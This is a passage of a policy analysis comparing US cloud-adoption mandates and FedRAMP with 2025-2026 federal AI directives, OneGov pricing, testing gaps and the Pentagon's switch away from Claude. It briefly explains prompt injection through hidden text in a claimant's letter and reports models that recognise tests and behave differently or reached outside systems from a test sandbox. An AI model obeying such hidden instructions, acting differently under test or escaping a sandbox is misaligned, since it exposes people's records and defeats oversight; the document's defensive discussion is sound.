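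Its deadlines are for policies and procedures. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems had the same time to write rules for AI in national security systems, consistent with M-25-21 where appropriate. The agencies had until 3 October to revise their purchasing so they could quickly bring in new models from several vendors. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due for internal review the same day.

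The Pentagon's instruction to deploy new models within 30 days came nearly nine months before drafts of common test methods were due. Cloud First had the same problem, because agencies were told to adopt cloud services before FedRAMP provided a common way to assess their security. The gap is less serious this time because the Pentagon already had its own test methods, but officials in different agencies could not compare results produced by different methods.

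Trump also ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Other governments worry that a foreign company could cut them off, and the US government now worries that its own suppliers could do the same.

The memorandum has no waiver from testing. It requires agencies to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, and its only waiver is from that requirement. An agency head may keep such a company for up to a year if national security requires it, but must personally report the decision to the White House within 30 days. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for keeping AI use within the law, but Trump did not say who formally accepts the risk of an individual system.

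### The OneGov deals

While OMB and the Pentagon wrote orders, GSA made AI almost free for agencies. It offered three well-known products in August and September 2025 through OneGov, a programme of government-wide deals with technology companies, at prices that covered a whole agency.

| Product | First price | Original end date | Terms as of 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise, from OpenAI | $1 per agency for the year | 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
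| Gemini for Government, from Google | $0.47 per agency | 2026 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok, from xAI | $0.42 per organization | March 2027 | Unchanged |

The first ChatGPT terms come from GSA (2025) and Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). The Grok terms come from Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025), and the latest terms from GSA's *Buy SI*. GSA first described the Gemini offer as valid through 2026, but FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported in August that it would expire on 30 September. GSA has since extended the offer.

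An agency with 100,000 employees paid the same $1 as one with 100, so the price did not reflect the cost of the service. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under OneGov's AI offers, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. If all those orders were at the first prices in the table, the companies received roughly $50 to $120 in total.

GSA claims that the AI deals have saved $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it now counts as having access. If GSA compared the promotional prices with normal ones, the figure overstates the saving, because many agencies would not have bought that much AI at full price.

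#### What happened at renewal

In August 2026, weeks before GSA's similar offers for ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were due to end, the agency did not answer FedScoop's questions about renewal. Google's reseller said only that agencies would have to renew at a per-user price. Agencies had spent a year building the tools into their work without knowing what they would cost after the offers ended.

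OpenAI's new deal runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026. Agencies now pay half the normal rate for each token, the small piece of text AI companies use to measure usage. GSA says there is no access fee or minimum spend. Claude moved to a similar arrangement, with 40% off until January 2029.

Suppose an agency's staff use $4 million of tokens a year at normal rates. The agency would have paid $1 under the first ChatGPT deal and would pay $2 million a year under the second. If use grows by half, the bill rises to $3 million. Because the discount is a percentage, the bill still changes with the normal rate and the amount of use. GSA describes the new pricing as stable, but it also warns agencies that costs can grow quickly and advises them to set limits.

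Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticized Microsoft's 2021 offer, argued in a March 2026 paper that the promotional prices hid the real costs, including the government's loss of bargaining power once staff relied on the tools. She thinks habit ties users to the products more than technical lock-in does. She told a webinar "I would weep" if she had to give up her own Claude account and the projects in it.

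The renewal terms are better than that argument might suggest. Agencies that accepted Microsoft's free security upgrade later moved to a much more expensive licence. OneGov's customers got a discount of 40% or 50%, can stop paying at any time, and have several competing products to choose from. Competition and GSA's bargaining for the whole government probably both helped. But agencies' price per token will hold until late 2028 only if the companies' normal rates don't rise, and nobody has agreed on a price after that.

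GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of 13 purchases at four agencies, found that vendors sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. Cloud Smart's principle of "solve before buy" is the opposite approach. GSA likewise advises agencies to start with a problem and a small group of users, but a $1 price for everybody gives them little reason to do either.

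#### Data terms

Vought's ban on training commercial AI with agency data should apply to the renewals. Whether it covers the first deals is less clear, because GSA announced all three before 30 September 2025, when the memo began to apply to new contracts. The ChatGPT renewal includes GSA's own AI terms for protecting government data. GSA leaves agencies to work out which data staff may enter and where the vendor stores it. GSA requires cloud providers to have a FedRAMP authorization or be "in the process" of getting one, a status GCC High had for nearly five years.

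### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

GSA's price list now uses "SI" instead of "AI" because of an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, except where a statute is involved. The term usually means a hypothetical intelligence beyond the best human minds, but in the order it means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

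The change therefore does not affect which systems the April memos cover. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions stayed the same for now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition. A broader or narrower definition could change the scope of later orders.

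Agencies do not have to rename old documents, and Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order sets no date for switching, so usage is mixed. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names. Anyone searching federal records after September 2026 needs to use both terms.

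### Milder and stronger orders abroad

The European Commission uses the phrase "AI first" for something much milder than the Pentagon does. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, it encouraged organizations to consider AI as a possible solution when they make strategic or policy decisions, while weighing the risks. This is a call to consider the technology first, like Britain's original cloud policy, and it is not binding. The Commission also encouraged public bodies to buy European and open-source AI. The EU's rules for high-risk uses are in a separate law, the AI Act.

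Britain also relied on encouragement. In January 2025 the government accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which recommended finding promising uses, testing them quickly and expanding the ones that worked. In March Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that officials should not spend substantive time on tasks that digital tools or AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. Taken literally, this makes AI the default wherever it performs well enough. But he said it in a speech, and set no deadline and no procedure for deciding when AI had met the standard.

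Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, with a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion), calls for more than 200 AI systems and the automation of all government processes by 2027. It also requires all government operations to run on a sovereign cloud. Like France's cloud policy, it combines the strongest form of mandate with a sovereignty condition. A local company, Core42, is building that cloud with Microsoft, which leaves the emirate partly dependent on American software.

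### The US orders beside Cloud First

Cloud First combined a firm deadline with advice about the risks. None of the three US sets of AI orders has quite that combination.

| | Cloud First, 2010–11 | OMB's memos, 2025 | Pentagon strategy, 2026 | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for use | One service in 12 months, three in 18 | None | New models within 30 days of release | None |
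| Exceptions | Only if no suitable cloud option existed, and none for the three services | Pilots, and waivers by the Chief AI Officer | A board can waive non-statutory rules | None from testing |
| Who provides assurance | The agency, then FedRAMP from 2012 | The agency, with an internal reviewer for high-impact uses | No body named | Agencies, using common test methods still to be written |
| Lock-in rules | Advice | Required contract terms | Replaceable parts and open connections | Several vendors, none able to disable a system |
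| Workforce | Advice | Training for operators of high-impact AI, with hiring encouraged | Hiring plans within 60 days | Training curriculum and a reserve of outside experts within 120 days |

All three are stricter about lock-in than Kundra, who offered only advice. An agency buying AI must put exit terms in the contract. Experience with cloud contracts suggests that such terms help only if someone is ready to use them. GAO found in April 2026 that four major agencies, including GSA, were not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI.

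OMB's memos are also stricter about harm to the public. Cloud First protected citizens only indirectly, by securing their data, and gave them no way to challenge a decision. Under M-25-21, a person turned down by a high-impact system should get a human review. This safeguard covers errors made by a system that is working as designed, whereas cloud reviews concentrated on whether outsiders could break in.

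The AI orders are weaker than the cloud mandates on independent assurance. Despite its delays, FedRAMP required vendors to be assessed by an outside party and let a central office read the results. Under M-25-21, the reviewer of a high-impact system works for the agency that wants to use it, and OMB need not see the assessment before the system goes live.

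## 2025 to 2026: what can be checked before an agency deploys a model

Many of the AI tools that federal agencies buy, including ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government, run on a vendor's computers. That makes them cloud services, so FedRAMP reviews them, and they get at least one check from outside the agency that wants to use them. But OMB created FedRAMP to find out whether vendors protect the government's data, and a service that protects data well can still give bad advice.

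### What a cloud authorization covers

Under its newest rules, FedRAMP judges a vendor by Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service does. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, counts 46 of them in ten families. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) requires vendors to manage every account and its privileges through automation, and to let users log in without passwords where feasible. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires them to log and monitor changes to the service and to automate the testing of those changes during deployment. The review still covers encryption and the repair of known flaws, as it did for GCC High.

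Suppose a federal agency uses an authorized cloud to run an assistant that answers the public's questions about benefits. A claimant types a question or uploads a letter, and the model replies using the agency's rules. The table shows which of the agency's own questions about the assistant the authorization settles.

| Question about the assistant | Does the authorization settle it? | What the agency still needs |
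|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor control who can log in to its systems? | Yes | Checks on its own staff's accounts |
| Does the vendor encrypt claimants' letters? | Yes | Someone to read the evidence |
| Does the vendor fix known software flaws promptly? | Yes | Someone to read the vendor's reports |
| Does the vendor log changes to the service? | Yes | Access to the logs |
| Is the advice correct under current benefit rules? | No | A test on cases with known answers |
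| Can text hidden in a letter take control of the assistant? | No | A test with hostile documents |
| Is the advice as good after the vendor changes the model? | No, though the vendor must log and test the change | The same tests again |
| Does the assistant treat claimants as it treated the testers? | No | Checks on a sample of live answers |

### How a secure assistant can still fail

If Congress raises the income limit for a benefit, the assistant may go on using the old figure and tell a claimant whose income is under the new limit that she doesn't qualify. The vendor would still meet every security indicator, because there was no breach. The claimant may never apply, which leaves her with no refusal to appeal. OMB presumes that AI used to decide who qualifies for benefits is high-impact and therefore needs testing, but an agency could argue that an assistant giving general advice doesn't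 decide who qualifies.

A language model receives the agency's instructions and the claimant's letter as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a letter, a technique called prompt injection. For example, white text on a white page could instruct the model to list other claimants' addresses. A caseworker would not see the text, but the model would process it and might follow the instruction. Log-in checks and encryption do not stop the attack, because the attacker has a valid account and uploads the file through the normal channel. Limits on access can reduce the harm, because an assistant that cannot open other people's records cannot reveal them. The agency usually sets those limits, and GAO found that agencies were weakest at the security work that was their own responsibility.

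Vendors also replace their models often. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that agencies could use its most powerful models, including GPT-5.5, in its FedRAMP environment, and that it planned to keep adding features through a change-notification process. According to AWS, vendors have to class each change as routine, adaptive or transformative, and each class has a different notice period. A new model that is better on average can still be worse at applying one agency's rules. The notice prompts an agency to repeat its tests, which it can do only if it has already written some.

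A good test result may not carry over to real use either. Test questions tend to be tidier than the ones claimants ask, and advanced models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, reported that leading models are becoming harder to oversee. For the benefits assistant, caseworkers can partly address these problems by checking a random sample of the answers claimants received.

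### FedRAMP 20x and its priority lane for AI

FedRAMP 20x replaces much of the written description in a traditional package with measurements. For example, a vendor that would once have written that it encrypted stored files instead runs a program that lists its storage, records which parts are encrypted, and produces results that other software can read. Assessors still review the evidence. After its second pilot ended in March 2026, FedRAMP (2026) reported that its own reviews went faster when an assessor had examined the code behind these checks and when the vendor had clearly defined what counted as a failure.

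The code matters because the vendor writes it. A vendor with 400 storage areas, 250 in one region and 150 in another, might write a program that checks only the first region. The program could report that every area it checked is encrypted, even though it missed the other 150. An assessor who reads the code can catch the mistake, but one who reads only the result probably can't. FedRAMP found that assessors in the pilot were unsure how deeply and how widely to test.

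Diagrams also became less important. FedRAMP's first 20x pilot made diagrams explaining the service optional, whereas missing diagrams had ended the first review of GCC High. The change is defensible because a direct measurement of encryption is better evidence than a drawing. But testing software checks only the connections its developers remembered, and a diagram can reveal the ones they missed. Several vendors in the second pilot did supply clear pictures of their systems in their own formats.

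The priority lane for AI opened on 18 August 2025. GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would give priority to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. The conditions, set out by FedRAMP (2025), were:

- business features such as single sign-on, which lets staff use one log-in for many services;
- a guarantee that anything a model learns from a customer's data stays with that customer unless it agrees otherwise;
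- availability through GSA's main purchasing schedule;
- demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the Chief Information Officers Council;
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

None of them concerns accuracy or resistance to hidden instructions.

ChatGPT Enterprise became the first product on the list on 2 September 2025. OpenAI planned to complete a low-impact authorization by early November, and on 27 April 2026 it announced a moderate-impact one that also covered its developer platform. FedRAMP opened the second pilot, for moderate-impact services, on 18 November 2025. It received 14 qualifying submissions and granted the first approvals on 6 March 2026.

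FedRAMP (2025) expected to open a public route for low and moderate services by the end of March 2026, but under the schedule in its *Propelling Change* (2026), it did not take those applications until 31 August. By 2 November it had certified its first product under the full rules at roughly the moderate level, an enterprise version of the AI search engine Perplexity. Nine weeks is fast compared with the 5.5 months that FedRAMP's old board averaged in 2018, but this is only one product, and Perplexity may have prepared well before applications opened.

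In May, FedRAMP (2026) also renamed authorizations "certifications" and replaced the impact levels with classes A to D. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D roughly match low, moderate and high. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) listed ChatGPT with a pilot Class C certification and Gemini for Government with a pilot Class B. Nearly 100 products had started the process, including some from Anthropic.

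Pilot certification required less than full certification. Under an earlier edition of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*, products from the first pilot had a year after authorization to address the indicators fully, provided they made progress every quarter. FedRAMP wrote in November that agencies were already using pilot products widely, but that it lacked the data to show this. In July it had stopped publishing figures on how many agencies reuse each certification. Outsiders therefore cannot see how widely agencies use an AI product with a pilot certification. This matters because GCC High was so hard to refuse after agencies had adopted it widely before its review was complete.

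### The case for the new method, and the people left to run it

FedRAMP 20x removes several of the old method's obstacles. Vendors need no sponsor, and they submit evidence that software can read and update continuously. FedRAMP also argues that letting vendors choose how to demonstrate their security frees them from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". If 20x works, agencies will get the automated monitoring after approval that GAO asked for in 2019.

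FedRAMP claimed only that automated checks could make up most of an assessment "for simple cloud-native services". An assistant on a newly built cloud may fit that description, but GCC High, which Microsoft built partly on decades-old software, did not. FedRAMP has not yet opened 20x to the most sensitive systems, and in October 2026 it was still asking for comments on the requirements for a Class D pilot.

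FedRAMP is running the new method with the roughly two dozen employees and $10 million budget left after the 2025 cuts. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had targeted the programme early. FedRAMP still has more staff than in 2017, but it now oversees far more services. According to ProPublica, the director has described the remaining staff as "entirely focused on" delivering authorizations. Even if software processes large numbers of machine-readable files, a person is needed to notice that a vendor's program has left out a region.

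Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the 2024 FedRAMP memo, rejects GSA's position that the programme supplies information and does not judge whether a service is secure enough. He told ProPublica that the public does not expect the programme to call itself "just a paper-pusher" when there is a security problem.

An agency that buys ChatGPT today starts with evidence gathered to a common standard, which it could not have done in 2010. ProPublica's reporter therefore goes a little too far in arguing that, with AI, the government has essentially returned to the years before FedRAMP, when each agency vetted products for itself. The comparison does fit the agency's next step, deciding whether that evidence is good enough. This step is harder with AI because the evidence covers the cloud service, and the agency has to judge the model as well.

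### NIST's overlays and the government testers

NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Each adapted version, which it calls an overlay, selects and adjusts the controls for one kind of system. It published a concept paper on 14 August 2025, four days before the priority lane for AI opened. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned uses:

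- generative assistants, such as ChatGPT;
- predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies;
- single AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own;
- groups of agents working together;
- the work of AI developers.

By late October 2026, the project page had only the concept paper and a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI. It had no draft for generative assistants, which FedRAMP had been fast-tracking for 14 months. The latest entry on the page records a name change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" to follow Trump's September order.

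The finished overlays would fill only part of the gap, because NIST limits them to protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. An overlay for assistants should cover hidden instructions, which threaten private records, but probably not whether the assistant's advice about benefits is correct.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also test models or write guidance on testing them. CAISI's draft guidance on misuse is for companies that develop models, not agencies that buy them. Newsday reported that in June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a process for leading AI companies to voluntarily share advanced models with cyber abilities. By September, the government had not published its framework for reviewing such models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's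 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) calls for the framework's release so that Congress can use it in writing AI law.

These efforts focus on dangers to the country, such as a model that can help hackers. A benefits agency has a different worry, and tests whose methods it cannot read would not help it much.

### Tests on the agency's own cases

An agency can test a model's accuracy with existing methods. The benefits office could collect 300 questions that claimants have asked, have experienced caseworkers write the correct answers, put the questions to the assistant and count its mistakes. The contract terms in OMB's 2025 purchasing memo allow such tests.

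The office can calculate how much uncertainty remains in the result. If the assistant makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen questions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, by a standard rule of thumb. At 500,000 questions a year, that would mean 5,000 wrong answers. If it gets nine of the 300 wrong, the true rate is probably between about 1.6% and 5.6%, so an updated model that gets six wrong is not clearly better. Testing on more questions would narrow the range.

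The workload is manageable, at least in this invented case. Writing 300 reference answers at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. If rechecking the assistant after each update takes 25 hours and the vendor updates it monthly, the work takes 400 hours in the first year. By comparison, FedRAMP spent 480 hours on its first, unfinished review of GCC High.

Agencies can share less of this testing than they could with cloud reviews. A test of a product's advice on veterans' benefits shows little about its advice on disability payments, so each agency has to write its own questions. Tests with hostile documents should carry over better, because a trick that works on a product at one agency will probably work on it at another. FedRAMP would be the natural place to collect those results, but the conditions for its priority lane do not require them.

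### Outside auditors for six AI companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of checks on frontier models, the most advanced ones: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The internal controls should keep models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached outside systems from a test environment without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own.

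The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire by 31 December an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The table compares these auditors with cloud-era assessors.

| | FedRAMP assessor | Auditor under the accord |
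|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays the firm | The cloud vendor | The AI company |
| What the firm examines | One cloud service | The company's controls on its frontier models |
| Which standard applies | FedRAMP's published rules | Minimum standards inside the company |
| Who receives the findings | FedRAMP and the agencies | A committee of the company's board |
| Who can refuse the product | Each agency's authorizing official, and FedRAMP for its certification | The company itself |

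In both arrangements the company under review pays the reviewer, which was already a problem in the GCC High case. With cloud services the government could partly correct this, because FedRAMP approved the assessors and could discipline them or reject a package they had recommended. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, a policy that Basu (2026) also stressed in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the task force, may let the industry set up its own body to write the standards.

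The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor hired by the end of December may have no settled standards to audit against for a month. The board committees aim to meet by the same January date to review compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

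The accord covers training as well as deployment, so the new auditors, if given real access, could still examine how a company tests a model before release and what it does when the model misbehaves, while a FedRAMP assessor sees only the finished cloud service. Agencies would benefit from reading the auditors' findings, but under the reported terms, those findings go to the company's board. The accord also covers only part of the market, since neither Perplexity, the first AI company with a full Class C certification, nor Microsoft signed it.

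None of this would test the benefits assistant. An auditor might find OpenAI's controls excellent even if the agency's assistant, which runs on an OpenAI model, still gave last year's income limit.

### Which methods exist, and which are ready

Agencies can check an AI system's cloud security and its accuracy on routine tasks before deploying it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity have all passed some form of FedRAMP review. To test accuracy, an agency needs past cases, staff time and the contract rights that OMB already requires. Current science allows such a test, so an agency that skips it is more likely to lack money, staff or time, the reasons agencies gave for not sponsoring cloud services.

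Government-wide standards are less mature. NIST has no draft overlay for assistants, FedRAMP's assessors have asked how deeply to test, and the accord's companies have not yet written the standards their auditors will use. Officials could speed up this work by adding reviewers and setting earlier deadlines.

Hidden instructions and behaviour that changes under test are harder problems, because more staff would not solve them. If 1,000 hostile letters all fail to trick the assistant, the tester knows only that those 1,000 fail. The rule of thumb for random questions does not apply, because an attacker does not choose letters at random and will keep trying until one works. Until testing improves, an agency's most reliable protection is to deny the assistant access to other claimants' records and the power to send messages or change a claim.

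## 2025 to 2026: the cloud predictions tested against the AI record

Commentators who compare the cloud mandates with the AI directives have drawn opposite lessons. In April 2026 ProPublica published three warnings about AI by the reporter who had investigated GCC High and Microsoft's 2021 offer. The first was that free products can lead to large bills later, which the reporter applied to the near-free OneGov tools. The second was that a review programme works only as well as its staff and budget allow, which the reporter connected to the cuts at FedRAMP. The third was that assessors paid by vendors are not fully independent, and the reporter noted that their assessments carry more weight now that FedRAMP has fewer people.

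*AI First* (2025), a proposal to the Australian state of Victoria from the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), draws the opposite lesson. In the early 2010s, Victoria told its agencies to evaluate cloud services first for new and renewed systems. It gave them security guidelines, record-keeping rules and training, and expanded its cloud projects in stages, which the association calls "pilot, prove, scale". AIIA considers this a success and wants the state to do the same with AI, starting with low-risk pilots such as summarizing documents. It warns that late adopters of the cloud "lagged behind and paid the price".

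Both have reasons to lean the way they do. AIIA speaks for the technology industry, which would sell the AI, and its account of Victoria relies mainly on the state's strategies and guidelines rather than on figures for costs, breaches or dependence. ProPublica has no commercial interest, but investigative reporters look for failures, and all three warnings are based on the US government's dealings with one vendor, Microsoft.

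AIIA and ProPublica disagree less than they seem to. AIIA asks agencies to consider AI, the mildest form of mandate, and wants safeguards from the start. ProPublica does not tell agencies to refuse AI. The two disagree about whether the safeguards, and the people to run them, will be in place when agencies start using the tools.

### Four predictions

The US cloud record suggests four things that should happen under the AI directives.

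| Prediction | Mechanism | Condition it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use will outrun review | An order raises demand at once, while reviewers and test methods take years | Firm deadlines, few testers, and a model the agency cannot examine | Agencies hold test results for most high-impact AI before they use it |
| Cheap entry will turn into dependence | Staff build their work around a tool until leaving costs more than paying a higher price | High costs of leaving and few good rivals | Agencies change supplier within months and without great loss |
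| Risk will fall to agencies that lack the staff to judge it | Central bodies issue rules and information, and agency officials sign | Too few experts in the agencies | Agencies hire evaluators, or a central body tests the AI for them and can refuse it |
| The order will be rewritten around security, buying and skills | Adoption stalls on those obstacles, so officials turn to removing them | An order that pushes use and leaves the obstacles in place | The order meets its aims unchanged, or officials rewrite it for unrelated reasons |

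Most of the evidence comes from two sources, and both have gaps. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA, reading 44 contracts and agreements, but it chose the 13 for variety, so they may not be typical. The other source is the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish each year. These are self-reported, and the Pentagon does not have to file one.

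### How AI differs from the cloud

The predictions assume that AI is similar enough to the cloud for the same causes to apply. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on the inventories, job listings and interviews with federal technologists, describes important differences. Officials could understand and audit earlier technologies, including the cloud, but even an AI system's developers may not know why it recommended denying someone a benefit.

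The contrast is slightly overstated, because FedRAMP's reviewers never learned how well GCC High protected data. But engineers who knew that system could in principle have drawn the missing diagrams, while no diagram would explain why a model denied a particular claim.

AI also changes faster. Brookings points out that agencies had years to plan earlier technology projects, while an AI pilot that starts today may be obsolete before it expands. Yet senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract under the ordinary rules can take two years. A GSA official compared the AI market to search engines in the early 2000s and advised against committing to the next AltaVista, a search engine that Google overtook.

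Costs are harder to forecast too. Agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins, so they would have started on the budget for the year beginning in October 2027 in the spring of 2026, months before they knew what ChatGPT would cost after the $1 offer. The Army rejected proposals to supply targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

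These differences do not all favour the same conclusion. Rapid change makes completed reviews go out of date sooner, which should make it easier for use to get ahead of review. Rapid change should also make long dependence on one supplier less likely, because this year's best product may not be the best next year.

### Use will outrun review

Agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Some of the growth comes from clearer reporting instructions, but Brookings thinks much of it is real. Agencies labelled 445 of the 2025 uses high-impact, and more than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

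A blank entry does not prove that nobody ran a test, and agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards, so some of the missing information was not yet due. But that deadline let agencies run high-impact systems for a year after OMB's order before they had to show what safeguards were in place. OMB had similarly given agencies two years to bring existing cloud services up to FedRAMP's standard.

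GAO found agencies that gave up testing or clear requirements to move quickly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a generative AI tool to help local communities plan for disasters. FEMA used an existing contract because a new one would have missed the agency's deadlines, but the existing contract did not let it require the vendor to keep testing the tool after the award. The Pentagon first funded Maven, which analyses images to identify possible military targets, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as soon as possible. Officials then found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries, and they are now adding performance measures to follow-on contracts.

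NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because AI services are varied and complex.

The mechanism is less certain than the outcome. OMB gave civilian agencies no deadline for using AI, and their use still got ahead of their paperwork. Encouragement from the White House, near-free tools and enthusiastic managers may be enough without a deadline. The Pentagon has a 30-day deadline for new models, but outsiders cannot see how well its testing keeps up because it publishes no inventory. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official with access to GenAI.mil described imposing a smaller mandate. Staff may not bring this official any product they have not run through AI at least once. The official said the rule was partly meant to make staff learn.

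The best objection is that delay also has drawbacks. In Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, a State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves its users about two hours a week. If that held for an agency with 10,000 users, the agency would forgo 520,000 hours of saved staff time during a six-month review. A review that long would be hard to justify for a tool that drafts routine letters, and the vendor might have replaced the model by the time the review ended.

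The objection is strong for most uses but weak for the most serious ones. Only about one use in eight is high-impact, so an agency could let staff summarize documents today and still test the system that helps decide who gets a benefit. Brookings also found that adoption is slower than the totals suggest. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or had not yet started, and technologists complained of a risk-averse culture. So agencies can adopt AI slowly and still fall behind in checking it.

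The evidence supports this prediction, although the predicted effect does not seem to require deadlines. The next inventories will be a fairer test because the deadline for documenting safeguards has passed. The number of waivers will be a poor measure of compliance because an agency that decides a tool is not high-impact never needs one. A low number could mean that agencies are complying well or that they are labelling few tools high-impact.

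### Cheap entry will turn into dependence

An AI model should be easier to replace than a data centre, because an agency's software sends text to the model and receives text back. The agency can often switch the software to another model without moving its records. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested how far this is true in a large organization.

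Claude was the first advanced AI model that the US government used for classified work, beginning in 2024. The Pentagon used it through Maven to analyse intelligence data, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report republished by the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected these terms and insisted on "all lawful purposes".

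On 27 February 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before given to a US company. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and allowed about six months for the change.

| Date in 2026 | Progress in replacing Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| Late August | The 180-day limit for removing Claude runs out |
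| 31 August | The Pentagon announces that Grok and ChatGPT have joined Gemini on GenAI.mil |
| 10 September | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, puts the classified work already moved at about 90% |
| Early October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

The change took a little over seven months, about five weeks longer than planned. That is fast compared with the cloud, where fewer than 1% of British customers change provider in a year and FedRAMP judged that refusing GCC High would be too disruptive. Alternatives were readily available. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Gemini was already on the portal when the other two arrived. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and combatant commanders were also calling small AI companies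 by April.

Accounts differ on how painful the move was. Michael called it "great", and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said it had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael was defending his department's decision, and Palantir, whose Maven software had used Claude, wants customers to believe that the software works with any model. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing them is painful. The BBC also cited several sources who said that Claude stayed in use until early October, including in operations against Iran (summarized in 吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Michael had said in September that all the Maven work moved months earlier. Both accounts can be right only if Claude was also running outside Maven.

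The Pentagon has not published what the change cost. It had a president's order and a great deal of money behind it, which a benefits agency facing a price rise would not have. The department did not wait for the courts. In late August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September, in a separate case under a different law, an appeals court sided with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Most of the work had moved by then.

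When reporters asked Michael about the replacements, he said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Those preferences don't show whether the new models identify targets as accurately as Claude did. If the Pentagon can change models in months but needs longer to test them, easy switching makes it more likely that it will use models before it has finished reviewing them.

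The Pentagon's dependence may also have shifted from models to Maven, which may be harder to replace if the models inside it are interchangeable. Michael's conclusion about models is still useful. He said that, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, the department had made a mistake by relying on just one model.

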